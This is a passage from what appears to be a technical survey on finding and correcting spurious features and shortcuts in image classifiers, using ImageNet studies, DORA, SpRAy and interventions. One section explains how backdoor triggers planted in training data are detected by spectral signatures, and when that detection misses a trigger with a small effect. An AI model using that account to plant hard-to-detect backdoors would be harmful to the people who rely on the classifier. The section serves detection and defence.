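Crowd workers decided whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit, and the majority answer was used. They were given a definition of the class and three example pictures. They also saw the five pictures that most activated the unit, heatmaps of the important regions, and versions of those five pictures altered to increase the activation. The altered pictures helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration amplified the wires.

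To save money, Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, chosen mainly because several models did especially well or badly on them. With five units per class, there were 1,160 units and 5,800 judgements. The workers labelled 160 units spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. There were at least 19 spurious units at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at the higher ranks, so examining more units per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

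Singla and Feizi then extended each label to more pictures. For each unit, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most, about 5 percent of the class, and asked workers to compare the top five of the 65 with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset contains 52,521 pictures with maps of their core and spurious regions.

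With these maps, one can test any other classifier by adding noise to a region and measuring the drop in accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 percent of the "drake" pictures. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This comparison may understate how much the classifier relies on the bird, since noise on the head leaves the rest of the body visible. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Averaged over all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

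Singla and Feizi also criticised the sparse-layer study for not highlighting the relevant region, since six pictures can share several patterns. This objection is fair, but their other complaint, that the method can't analyse ordinary networks, is harder to accept, because the study's crowd workers looked for spurious patterns in an ordinary ResNet-50. Singla and Feizi's own method misses signals that have no location in the picture, such as a person's gender. It would miss the JPEG settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied for the same reason.

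### What the most activating pictures hide

Even the extended check covers only the top 5 percent of a class. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) argue that lower-ranked pictures are often more informative. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts from dSprites. In about 60 percent of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

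The six pictures with the highest score for "square" all showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal the shortcut. But of six random pictures with a score near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, and the rest included squares that were not on the left. The network had learned to associate the left side with squares. Accuracy on fair test pictures would not have revealed this, because a correlation of this strength had slightly improved accuracy.

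The wolf classifier shows why this happens. It gives its highest score to a wolf on snow, and a person looking at such pictures will naturally say "wolf". The informative pictures, an empty snowfield and a wolf on grass, score in the middle of the range.

O'Mahony and colleagues then used the middle range to repair classifiers. They selected pictures with scores near zero, removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest by their activations, inspected the groups, and refitted the last layer on a balanced selection. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95 percent of the training birds are on the matching background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. It rose from 68.4 to 87.8 percent, and average accuracy fell by less than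 one point. On hair colour in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8 to 85.5 percent, and average accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

These results concern class scores, and O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden units to future work. So nobody has shown how many labels in *Salient ImageNet* would change if workers also saw images that activate a unit only moderately. Adding a few such images to each panel would take little work.

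### When context is legitimate evidence

The workers had to label everything outside the object as spurious, including the water around a boat. Wang and Jordan give a causal reason for this distinction, which is that a core feature is a sufficient cause of the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture makes "dog" the right answer, but adding grass doesn't. However, a blurred shape on open water is more likely to be a boat than the same shape on a motorway, and people use such context too.

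Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, accept this and look for a narrower fault. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier choose the class when the object is absent. Snow is harmful in the wolf classifier because an empty snowfield passes the cut-off. If the score were 1.0 times shape plus 0.4 times snow, snow would still help with a half-hidden wolf, but an empty snowfield would score only 0.4.

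Harmful features cause two kinds of error. The classifier may assign a class to pictures that contain no object of that class, as when it labels a bird feeder "hummingbird". Or it may confuse two classes that share the feature. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains. They appear more often with fireboats in the training pictures, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

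This definition leaves out the reverse error, where the classifier misses an object because its usual context is absent. A classifier that can't recognise a cow on a beach may never label an empty meadow "cow". The noise test in *Salient ImageNet* comes closer to measuring the reverse error, because it adds noise to the water while the bird stays in the picture.

### Splitting a class score into principal components

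Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a method they call class-wise neural PCA. For one class, it works as follows.

1. **Split the score.** Multiply each activation before the last layer by its weight for the class, which gives the list ψ = (w1·h1, …, wd·hd). Its entries add up to the class score, apart from the constant b.
2. **Find the components.** Calculate ψ for every training picture of the class, subtract the average list ψ̄, and apply principal component analysis. This gives perpendicular directions v1, …, vd of length 1.
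3. **Convert them back into score.** The contribution of component l to the score of a picture is

αl = (sum of the entries of vl) × (ψ − ψ̄)·vl.

The contributions of all components add up to the class score minus a constant.

4. **Choose ten components.** For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a plain grey picture and change its pixels to increase αl. Keep the ten whose pictures get the highest probability for the class.
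5. **Label them.** A person sees the synthetic picture, the five training pictures with the highest αl, and heatmaps. The component counts as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly shows something other than the object, the training pictures consistently contain it, and the heatmaps highlight it.

In the wolf example, suppose for now that shape and snow have separate units, so that ψ = (0.6a, 0.8s), and that half of the training wolves stand on snow. Shape is 1 in all of these pictures, so only the snow entry varies. The first component is therefore the snow unit, and its contribution is 0.8·(s − 0.5), which is 0.4 for a wolf on snow and −0.4 for a wolf on grass. If every wolf stood on snow, snow would not vary, and no component would represent it. Ranking units by their average contribution, as Singla and Feizi did, would still include the snow unit in that case.

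A different drawback of averages is that the top units of a class often respond to the same pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the same robust network and compared the top five results for each class. For "badger", three of the five units had the same five most activating pictures. For "groom", four units responded to very similar pictures, yet the crowd workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. The components for "groom", by contrast, included a bride, ceiling lights and trees. For "hummingbird", the units missed the bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15 percent of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15 percent.

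Labelling took one researcher about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. This check removes false alarms but can't recover features that the first person missed. The unit-based approach found 630 features in 357 classes, but it doesn't require that a feature can trigger the class on its own.

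### Spurious ImageNet

The study's most convincing part is its test on real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million OpenImages pictures by αl and looked for ones that contain the spurious feature but not the object. They found many that the robust network and three ordinary classifiers all assigned to the wrong class, including feeders classified as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". For hummingbirds they also searched Flickr, because OpenImages has few pictures of feeders.

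They built a test collection, Spurious ImageNet, from such pictures. It has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, with one spurious feature per class. A picture was included only if two people agreed that it showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers chose the wrong class.

The collection measures how much a classifier depends on each spurious feature by AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier gives a higher class probability to a random ImageNet test picture of the class than to a random picture with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the feature should score 1. The table below gives the mean AUROC over the 100 classes for some of the classifiers in the study. The last column shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction explained after the table.

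| Classifier | Training pictures | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

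Every classifier trained only on ImageNet scored well below 1, although the search had used a single weak network. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training images are mainly responsible. More accurate classifiers tended to do better, but there were exceptions. For example, the ResNet-101 was more accurate than the ResNet-50 but depended much more on spurious features.

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, helped considerably. It has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training rewards a network for telling them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Part of the benefit disappears when the network is then adapted to the usual 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt-L's score fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after this step.

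A high AUROC can hide many errors, because it only compares the two groups of pictures. One version of ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it gave that label to more than 70 percent of the handwriting pictures. It was just a little more confident when there was a real quill. For "puck", the AUROC was 0.69 and the network gave every test picture the label. The puck is tiny or invisible in most training pictures, so the network had learned hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

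ImageNet's lack of a bird feeder class only partly explains why the classifiers label feeders "hummingbird". With no correct label among the 1,000 available, "hummingbird" is a sensible guess. But some of the pictures show bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of the classes. A classifier can also assign a low probability to its top class, which would improve its AUROC.

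Using four classifiers to help select the pictures also exaggerates the problem for those four. As a check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 pictures of feeders, canal buildings and US flags without using any classifier. The robust network labelled 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", so the effect is real at least for these three features and this network.

### The SpuFix correction

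Since the components add up to the class score, one can remove the spurious ones without retraining. SpuFix subtracts their positive contributions:

corrected score = score − Σl max(αl, 0),

where the sum runs over the spurious components of the class. It keeps negative contributions because they may have a different meaning.

To transfer the correction to another classifier, one needs the matching direction in that classifier's own list of weighted activations, ψ′. Neuhaus and colleagues take the direction b of length 1 along which ψ′ varies most closely with αl over the training pictures of the class. This has a simple solution,

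b ∝ Σ (ψ′ − ψ̄′)·αl,

with the sum over those pictures. If a class has several spurious features, their directions may overlap, so a least-squares fit first divides the activations among them. The rest is as before. Nobody has to label anything again for the new classifier.

On the robust network, SpuFix raised the AUROC for 95 of the 100 classes. "Bookshop" went from 0.332 to 0.932 and "flagpole" from 0.279 to 0.819. Test accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because the network had been correctly labelling some pictures in which the object isn't visible. SpuFix and the test collection both rely on αl, which could inflate the result, but SpuFix also reduced the number of wrong labels on the 30 independently collected pictures from 21 to 7.

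Other classifiers gained much less, often under 0.01, and their accuracy hardly changed. For these, SpuFix takes little compute and is harmless, but it leaves most of their dependence on spurious features in place.

One possible reason for incomplete correction is that the method multiplies each unit by its weight before finding directions, so its result depends on how the features are distributed over the units. The following table shows the results of applying SpuFix to the wolf classifier, first with separate units for shape and snow and then with the mixed units u1 and u2. As before, half of the training wolves stand on snow.

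| Picture | Original score | SpuFix, separate units | SpuFix, mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Snow, no wolf | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

SpuFix lowers the empty snowfield's score below the cut-off of 0.7 when the units are separate, but has no effect on it when they are mixed. With mixed units, the component still measures snow correctly among wolf pictures, but it also responds to wolf shape, which was the same in all the training pictures. When the wolf is missing, the component's contribution falls to −0.37, so SpuFix has nothing positive to remove. Two units are an extreme case, and features have more room to stay separate with 2,048 units. SpuFix does not recover the wolf on grass with either separate or mixed units because it only lowers scores.

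### How current encoders fare

Many image classifiers now consist of a large pretrained encoder with a small classifier on top, and there is some evidence that the best encoders no longer fall for the older tests. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to measure how well sparse autoencoders isolate a spurious background. Their score was

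(accuracy after removing the background latents − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training data − original accuracy).

The score was dropped because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the background shortcut. The score's denominator is then close to zero, so the result is mostly noise. The paper mentions this in an appendix but gives no explanation or accuracy figures. Overall accuracy can also be high while accuracy on one small group is low.

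Results by group are less reassuring for small encoders. *A²* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 94.9 percent on Waterbirds for the largest DINOv2, compared with 72.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The smallest DINOv2 reached 78.7 percent, about 12 points below its average accuracy. Both DINOv2 figures come from classifying only the centre of each picture, where the birds tend to be, which removes much of the background. With random crops, which can miss the bird, the smallest model's worst-group accuracy fell to 32.4 percent.

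The background can also influence a classifier's output when the predicted label is correct. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested frozen SigLIP and CLIP models. SigLIP reached about 94 percent accuracy on one version of Waterbirds, but the margin between its label scores still varied with the background. A system that refuses to answer when the margin is small would therefore refuse more often on some backgrounds than on others.

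Harder tests still expose large failures. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) used UrbanCars, a dataset with several shortcuts at once. A linear classifier on CLIP's representation was 39 percent accurate on the worst combination, 45 points below its overall accuracy. The paper's correction reduced this gap to 9 points. Together, these results suggest that Waterbirds has become too easy for the largest encoders, not that they ignore backgrounds.

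Researchers still use the features from the ImageNet search to test models. *From What to How* (2025) combined 50 of them with new failures of CLIP, which it found by looking for internal components that contribute unusually strongly to a class. CLIP was more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers were, and larger versions did better. CLIP did much worse on two problems that a search for suspicious backgrounds alone would miss: ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine, and writing in the picture.

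It might also attribute errors to the background when they have another cause. People have used the CounterAnimals collection to show that CLIP depends on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels, measured how the predictions changed, and traced the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in size and confusion between similar animals. A photograph of an animal in an unusual place often differs in these respects too, so lower accuracy on such photographs is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the background.

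## Finding abnormal units, unusual decisions and planted triggers

In the ImageNet searches, people looked at the leading features of each class, one class at a time. Looking only at what stands out takes less work. A unit may respond to something unlike anything the rest of its layer responds to. A group of predictions may depend on a part of the picture that the classifier doesn't use for other predictions. Or the classifier may react to a trigger, a pattern that someone planted in the training data to create a backdoor. A method that finds one of these can easily miss the others, because an ordinary unit can take part in an unusual decision, and a trigger may not appear in any picture the investigator has.

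### Units unlike the rest of their layer

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, look for odd units without using any photographs. Instead, the network supplies its own test pictures.

1. For each unit in a layer, synthesise several pictures that activate it as strongly as possible, each from a different random start. A typical setting is five pictures per unit and 500 steps per picture.
2. Run the pictures made for unit i through the network and average the activation of every unit in the layer. This gives a list ri = (ri1, …, rik), where rij is the average activation of unit j on unit i's pictures.
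3. Calculate the distance between every two units from the angle between their lists,

d(i, j) = √[(1 − cos(ri, rj)) / 2],

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 0.71 if they are at right angles.

4. Flag the most isolated units, for example the top 1 percent. The usual choice here is the local outlier factor, which compares a unit's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own.
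5. Look at the synthetic pictures of the flagged units.

Suppose a layer has one unit for pointed ears, one for muzzles and one for watermarks, with the following average activations.

| Pictures made for | Ear unit | Muzzle unit | Watermark unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear unit | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Muzzle unit | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Watermark unit | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The ear and muzzle units are 0.24 apart because the pictures for one also activate the other. The watermark unit stands out because it is 0.69 from the ear unit and 0.68 from the muzzle unit.

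Bykov and colleagues tested the distances on a network whose abnormal outputs were known, a ResNet18 trained on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. They checked whether outlier detectors could pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. With the local outlier factor, the distance above reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for ordinary correlations between activations on real pictures. Averaged over five outlier detectors, however, the correlations did slightly better (0.80 against 0.76). A variant that compares only how two units respond to each other's pictures averaged 0.89. The test was easy, because white digits on a black background differ from photographs in almost every respect.

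### Watermark detectors in standard networks

The more useful results come from three networks that many developers download and adapt. In each network, Bykov and colleagues flagged about 1 percent of the units in a late layer as abnormal.

| Network | Units in the layer | Flagged units | Text detectors identified among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
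| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |

In ResNet18, the synthetic pictures for one flagged unit contained strokes that looked like Chinese characters. To check this, the researchers took 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random common characters to a copy of each. The unit's activation separated the copies from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Six units close to it also responded to the characters, but the outlier detector had flagged none of them, and the researchers found them only by looking at the flagged unit's neighbours.

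ResNet18 often classified the synthetic pictures for these units as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Synthetic pictures made for those class scores contained similar strokes. This gives an investigator a short list of classes to check, and others had already found the watermark in the "carton" class. Unexpectedly small distances can also be a clue. The outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close together although the objects look nothing alike, and the real pictures that strongly activated both outputs had watermarks in common.

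Across the three networks, the method flagged 29 of the 2,816 units, and six of those were text detectors. This greatly reduces the work of inspecting units, but the result depends on the cut-off. The method missed a unit for Latin text in DenseNet121 until the researchers raised the share of flagged units to 3.5 percent.

They then retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays. The Latin text unit still detected text, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.84 before, and the Chinese text unit also remained. This is a concern because printed marks on X-rays can act as shortcuts for medical classifiers. But the researchers measured only what the units respond to, so it is unknown whether the X-ray classifier uses these units.

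### What DORA gains and misses without data

An investigator may not have a model's training pictures, and a substitute collection can be misleading. OpenAI, for example, has not released CLIP's training data. One unit in CLIP's image encoder responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet pictures that activate the unit most give a wrong idea of what it detects. A picture synthesised to activate the unit makes the subject recognisable, and the synthesis method needs no data.

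Synthetic pictures have drawbacks too. They can be hard to interpret and, as Cammarata's work on the cat-and-car unit shows, can suggest the wrong label. They also give somewhat less accurate distances. When Bykov and colleagues compared the distances between class outputs with distances in meaning between the class names, using eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation was 0.40 with synthetic pictures and 0.50 with real ones.

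An outlier unit is not always a fault. In CLIP, the researchers flagged six of 2,048 units as outliers. The most isolated one responded to white backgrounds, which is odd for such a late layer, but the other five seemed to detect rare, natural things. An encoder trained on broader data will probably have more of these legitimate outliers.

Missing an abnormal unit is a more serious error for a diagnosis than flagging a normal one. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA assumes unwanted behaviour is rare within the layer. If many units respond to watermarks, they are one another's neighbours, so none is isolated and DORA can miss them all. The six unflagged units in ResNet18 may be a small example of this.

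A unit for a spurious feature can also resemble the network's other units. A snow unit would probably lie close to units for ice, mountains and ski slopes, so DORA would not flag it, even if the wolf score depended on it almost entirely. Because the distances use only the pictures that activate a unit most, a unit that responds strongly to fur and weakly to watermarks would look like an ordinary fur unit.

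### Clustering the heatmaps of a class

Finding a "wolf" decision that was based on snow requires comparing decisions instead of units. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to do this. SpRAy groups the heatmaps of a class so that a person can look at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps.

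The researchers compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of the class and shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20. They then link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be the diagonal matrix that contains each heatmap's number of links. The eigenvalues of

L = D − W

reveal the number of groups, because L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the others. (In practice, the researchers use a rescaled version of L.)

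For example, suppose three similar heatmaps highlight the animal and two similar heatmaps highlight a watermark. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the groups raises the second eigenvalue to only about 0.08, while the third stays near 2. Real groups are seldom completely separate, so the researchers look for a similar jump after a few small eigenvalues. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group. Small or well-separated groups are the most important to inspect, since they may show the classifier reaching its answer in an unusual way.

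### The horse watermark and the aeroplane border

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that computes statistics from small image patches and classifies the image using a weighted sum of them. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 82 and 80 percent.

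For the older classifier, the heatmaps of the horse pictures fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, highlighted a source tag, a small line of text near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the deep network's output.

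Clustering the pictures instead of their heatmaps did not reveal the tag, which covers only a few pixels. Comparing the two classifiers' performance did not reveal it either, because the largest differences were in classes such as "bird", "dog" and "sheep", and the difference for "horse" looked unremarkable.

People had already noticed the horse tag by reading individual heatmaps, so SpRAy only recovered a known flaw. It gave a better demonstration by finding a flaw in the deep network that earlier readers of its heatmaps had missed in all 20 classes. This network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others with strips made by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for "aeroplane". The eigenvalues for that class had unusually large jumps, which led the researchers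 to the group that showed this flaw. Filling the strips differently changed the network's output considerably.

The horse tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag ended up in different places in portrait and landscape images.

### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

A person can examine the eigenvalues of 20 classes by hand, but not those of ImageNet's 1,000, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* adds a score for ranking the classes. For each class, the researchers cluster the heatmaps in several ways and measure how far apart each clustering's centres are relative to the spread within its clusters. The average over all clusterings is the class's separability score. A high score suggests that the classifier identifies the class in clearly different ways.

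The first test of the method used ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In each network's training data, a fifth of the examples of one digit were coloured. The heatmaps of coloured and white examples separated clearly in six of the ten networks. Some of the others had hardly learned the colour. But one often mistook coloured digits for an 8, so it had learned the colour, and its score was still close to zero.

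The researchers analysed the standard VGG16 on ImageNet. The class "laptop" scored especially high because many of its pictures show the same computer-drawn laptop lid from the same angle. In other separate clusters, they found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes and, for the class "stole" (a kind of scarf), the heads of shop mannequins.

To check the ranking, the researchers judged for themselves whether there was a suspicious feature in each of the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had such a feature. In the random sample, it ranked the classes hardly better than chance. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also had suspicious features, so a low score is no reason to consider a class safe. The researchers call a high score an excellent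 indicator, but this evidence supports that only at the very top of the list.

They also clustered relevance inside the network. Simple features in a fixed place, such as the laptop lid and the grey border, separated best when relevance was clustered at the pixel level. For "swimming trunks", clusters separated best in a middle layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained good pictures of trunks. The suspicious cluster, with bare upper bodies, was third, so someone who inspected only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

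### Removing the features found

The same study tests two ways of removing a suspicious feature. The first is to add the feature to training pictures of other classes and continue training. The feature then no longer indicates a single class, so it is less useful for classification.

The researchers did this with VGG16 on 100 ImageNet classes and trained a second copy on unchanged pictures for comparison. They then pasted the feature onto every test picture. When the feature was the jigsaw-piece pattern, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network kept about 50 percent. The treatment also helped clearly with the Chinese watermark from "carton" and slightly with the mannequin heads. Accuracy on unchanged pictures did not visibly drop.

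It made almost no difference for the garbage-truck watermark. Pasting this watermark onto test pictures had barely affected either network, even though the heatmaps highlighted it and formed a separate cluster. A distinct cluster is therefore a reason to test a feature, but does not show that the feature can change many answers.

The second approach needs no retraining. The researchers fit a CAV v of length 1 that separates pictures with the feature from pictures of the same class without it, and let z be the average activations of the pictures without it. While the network runs, they replace the activations x with

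x − [v·(x − z)]·v.

This sets the amount of the feature to its usual level in clean pictures and leaves the activations unchanged in all directions at right angles to v. In the wolf classifier, a wolf on snow has the activations (1.41, 0), and v is the snow direction (0.71, −0.71). If z is taken from wolves on grass, the result is (0.71, 0.71), the activations of a wolf on grass.

The most serious case involved the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs, where coloured plasters appear next to ordinary moles but not in the other classes. A classifier could therefore mistake a cancer beside a plaster for a harmless mole. When the researchers added the plaster vector to every picture's activations in a middle layer of their classifier, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30. The correction brought it back to 0.96.

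This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction removes the same vector that the researchers had just added. Even at the input, where the vector did not represent plasters properly, the correction raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83. The study's three examples with unaltered photographs are better evidence, because a correction in a deeper layer moved relevance from the plasters to the moles.

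A vector fitted on one class may also fail on another. For a network that labels faces as male or female, the researchers fitted a vector for shirt collars using only pictures of men. The vector also picked up uncovered ears, and in one picture of a woman it apparently responded to long hair as if it were a collar. Applying the correction in the deepest layer tested fixed the labels of 8.4 percent of the misclassified men and 3.1 percent of the misclassified women, but it also gave wrong labels to 0.4 percent of the men and 0.9 percent of the women who had been classified correctly. Because the network had been 94 percent accurate, the new errors outnumbered the corrected ones, and overall accuracy fell.

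### Why a backdoor is easier to separate

A natural shortcut and a backdoor can involve exactly the same pattern, but they differ in what else is in the picture. Snow helps a wolf classifier in pictures that also contain a wolf, so the snow and the animal are both evidence for the same class. A backdoor trigger has to produce the attacker's chosen class in pictures of other things, so it must outweigh everything else the classifier detects in them.

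*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* compares a shortcut with a backdoor, using the same patch of 3 × 3 pixels for both. The researchers trained a simple network on each of two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the shortcut version, the patch appeared on a quarter of the "airplane" pictures. In the backdoor version, it appeared on pictures of other things mislabeled as "airplane".

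They then applied a detection method from 2018 called spectral signatures. For all training pictures with a given label, it takes the activations ai in one layer, subtracts their average ā, and finds the direction v of length 1 along which they vary most. The suspicion score of picture i is

si = [(ai − ā)·v]².

The score separated pictures with and without the patch perfectly in the backdoor version (AUROC 1.0), but was no better than guessing in the shortcut version (AUROC about 0.5).

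An example shows how the same patch can give such different results. Suppose the "airplane" pictures vary mainly in their background, from sky to runway, with a variance of 1. If a tenth of the pictures with this label have a trigger that shifts their activations by 10, the trigger adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. The activations then vary most along the trigger direction. Pictures with the trigger lie 9 from the average and score 81, while the others lie 1 from it and score 1.

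Now suppose that a quarter of the pictures have a shortcut that shifts their activations by only 1, because the airplane itself already supports the answer. The shortcut adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 1² ≈ 0.19. The activations still vary most along the direction from sky to runway. The scores therefore measure the background and can't be used to detect the patch.

The method could miss a backdoor whose effect on the activations is small compared with the normal variation within the class. It could also raise a false alarm if a class contains two very different kinds of legitimate picture. The experiment was small, and both networks labelled fewer than half of the clean test pictures correctly. A perfect score with one patch and one network is weak evidence about backdoors in large classifiers. The contrast between the two results is more convincing than either result alone, because the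 patch was the same in both.

Spectral signatures also identify the odd pictures but not the trigger, so someone still has to look at those pictures and work out what they have in common. The original proposal was to delete them and retrain the network. That is reasonable for a backdoor, where the pictures have wrong labels anyway, but deleting every picture of a wolf on snow would throw away many correctly labelled pictures.

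All of this requires the training pictures that contain the trigger. A company that downloads a finished classifier usually doesn't have them, and its own pictures are unlikely to contain the trigger, so clustering their activations or heatmaps won't reveal it. DORA could in principle find a unit that responds to the trigger, because it makes its own pictures. But that unit would have to differ from the others in its layer, and Bykov and colleagues tested the method on digits and text detectors, not on backdoors.

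## Testing a diagnosis and repairing the classifier

A text detector in a chest X-ray network, a watermark subspace for "carton" and a latent that activates on snow are all suspected shortcuts. The evidence comes from what activates a feature or how an attribution method divides a score, and both can mislead, as the heatmaps of the garbage-truck watermark did. The diagnosis therefore remains a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and the output changes as predicted.

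The prediction has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. If the wolf classifier relies on snow as described, replacing the snow behind a wolf with grass should lower the score from 1.4 to 0.6, and adding snow to an empty meadow should raise it from 0 to 0.8. The prediction should also distinguish the diagnosis from rival explanations. Snow is bright, so a classifier that relies on bright ground would pass both tests. A picture of a wolf on white sand would help tell the two apart.

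### Three interventions and their blind spots

A researcher can edit the picture, ablate the internal feature, or add the feature to the activations of a picture that lacks it. The edit replaces the snow behind a wolf with grass, the ablation sets one snow latent to zero for the unedited picture, and the addition activates that latent for an empty meadow. The following table shows how the wolf score would change in each test.

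| How the classifier works | Edit | Ablate | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent carries snow | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Four latents carry snow, each with a quarter of the effect | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Two latents carry snow, and the next layer uses the larger value | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| The latent detects snow, but the score depends on bright ground | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier relies on snow in the first three rows. Ablating one latent would miss this in the third row, and probably in the second, where the score falls only to 1.2 and the answer stays "wolf". Editing the picture gives the same result in all four rows, so it can't identify the internal feature or rule out brightness as the cause.

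**Editing the picture** tests the whole classifier, but an edit rarely changes one thing at a time. Blurring a patch removes everything in it and creates an unnatural texture that the classifier may react to. Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as those of Klotz and colleagues, reduce this problem. The edit may also be in the wrong place. Vision transformers mix information from the whole picture. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports that the patch where a latent is active is often not what activates it. One latent in CLIP seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed the eyes and nose, so blurring only the mouth would test just part of that feature.

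Ablating the feature doesn't change the image, but the result depends on the value that replaces the feature. Zero can be an unusual value for a direction that is normally active, so the average value in clean images is often safer. With an SAE, replacing the activations with their reconstruction also adds the reconstruction error. Subtracting only the latent's contribution avoids this.

**Adding the feature** tests whether the later layers respond to it, even if the network never produces it in that way for a real picture. A large enough addition can also change the classifier's output just because the activations no longer resemble those of any picture.

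Ablation and addition can give contradictory results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a small artificial model with known features. Suppose fur and snow lie in opposite directions along one axis, and an SAE has a latent that points towards fur. If the sign is ignored, this latent also matches snow perfectly. But snow gives it a negative score, which the SAE sets to zero, so ablating the latent in a snowy picture does nothing. Subtracting the latent's direction from the activations still adds snow. In Bal's model, of 22 features with a closely matching latent, two had no effect when ablated in a well-trained SAE, and 17 had none in a poor one. It is therefore worth checking that a latent is active in the test pictures before interpreting a failed ablation.

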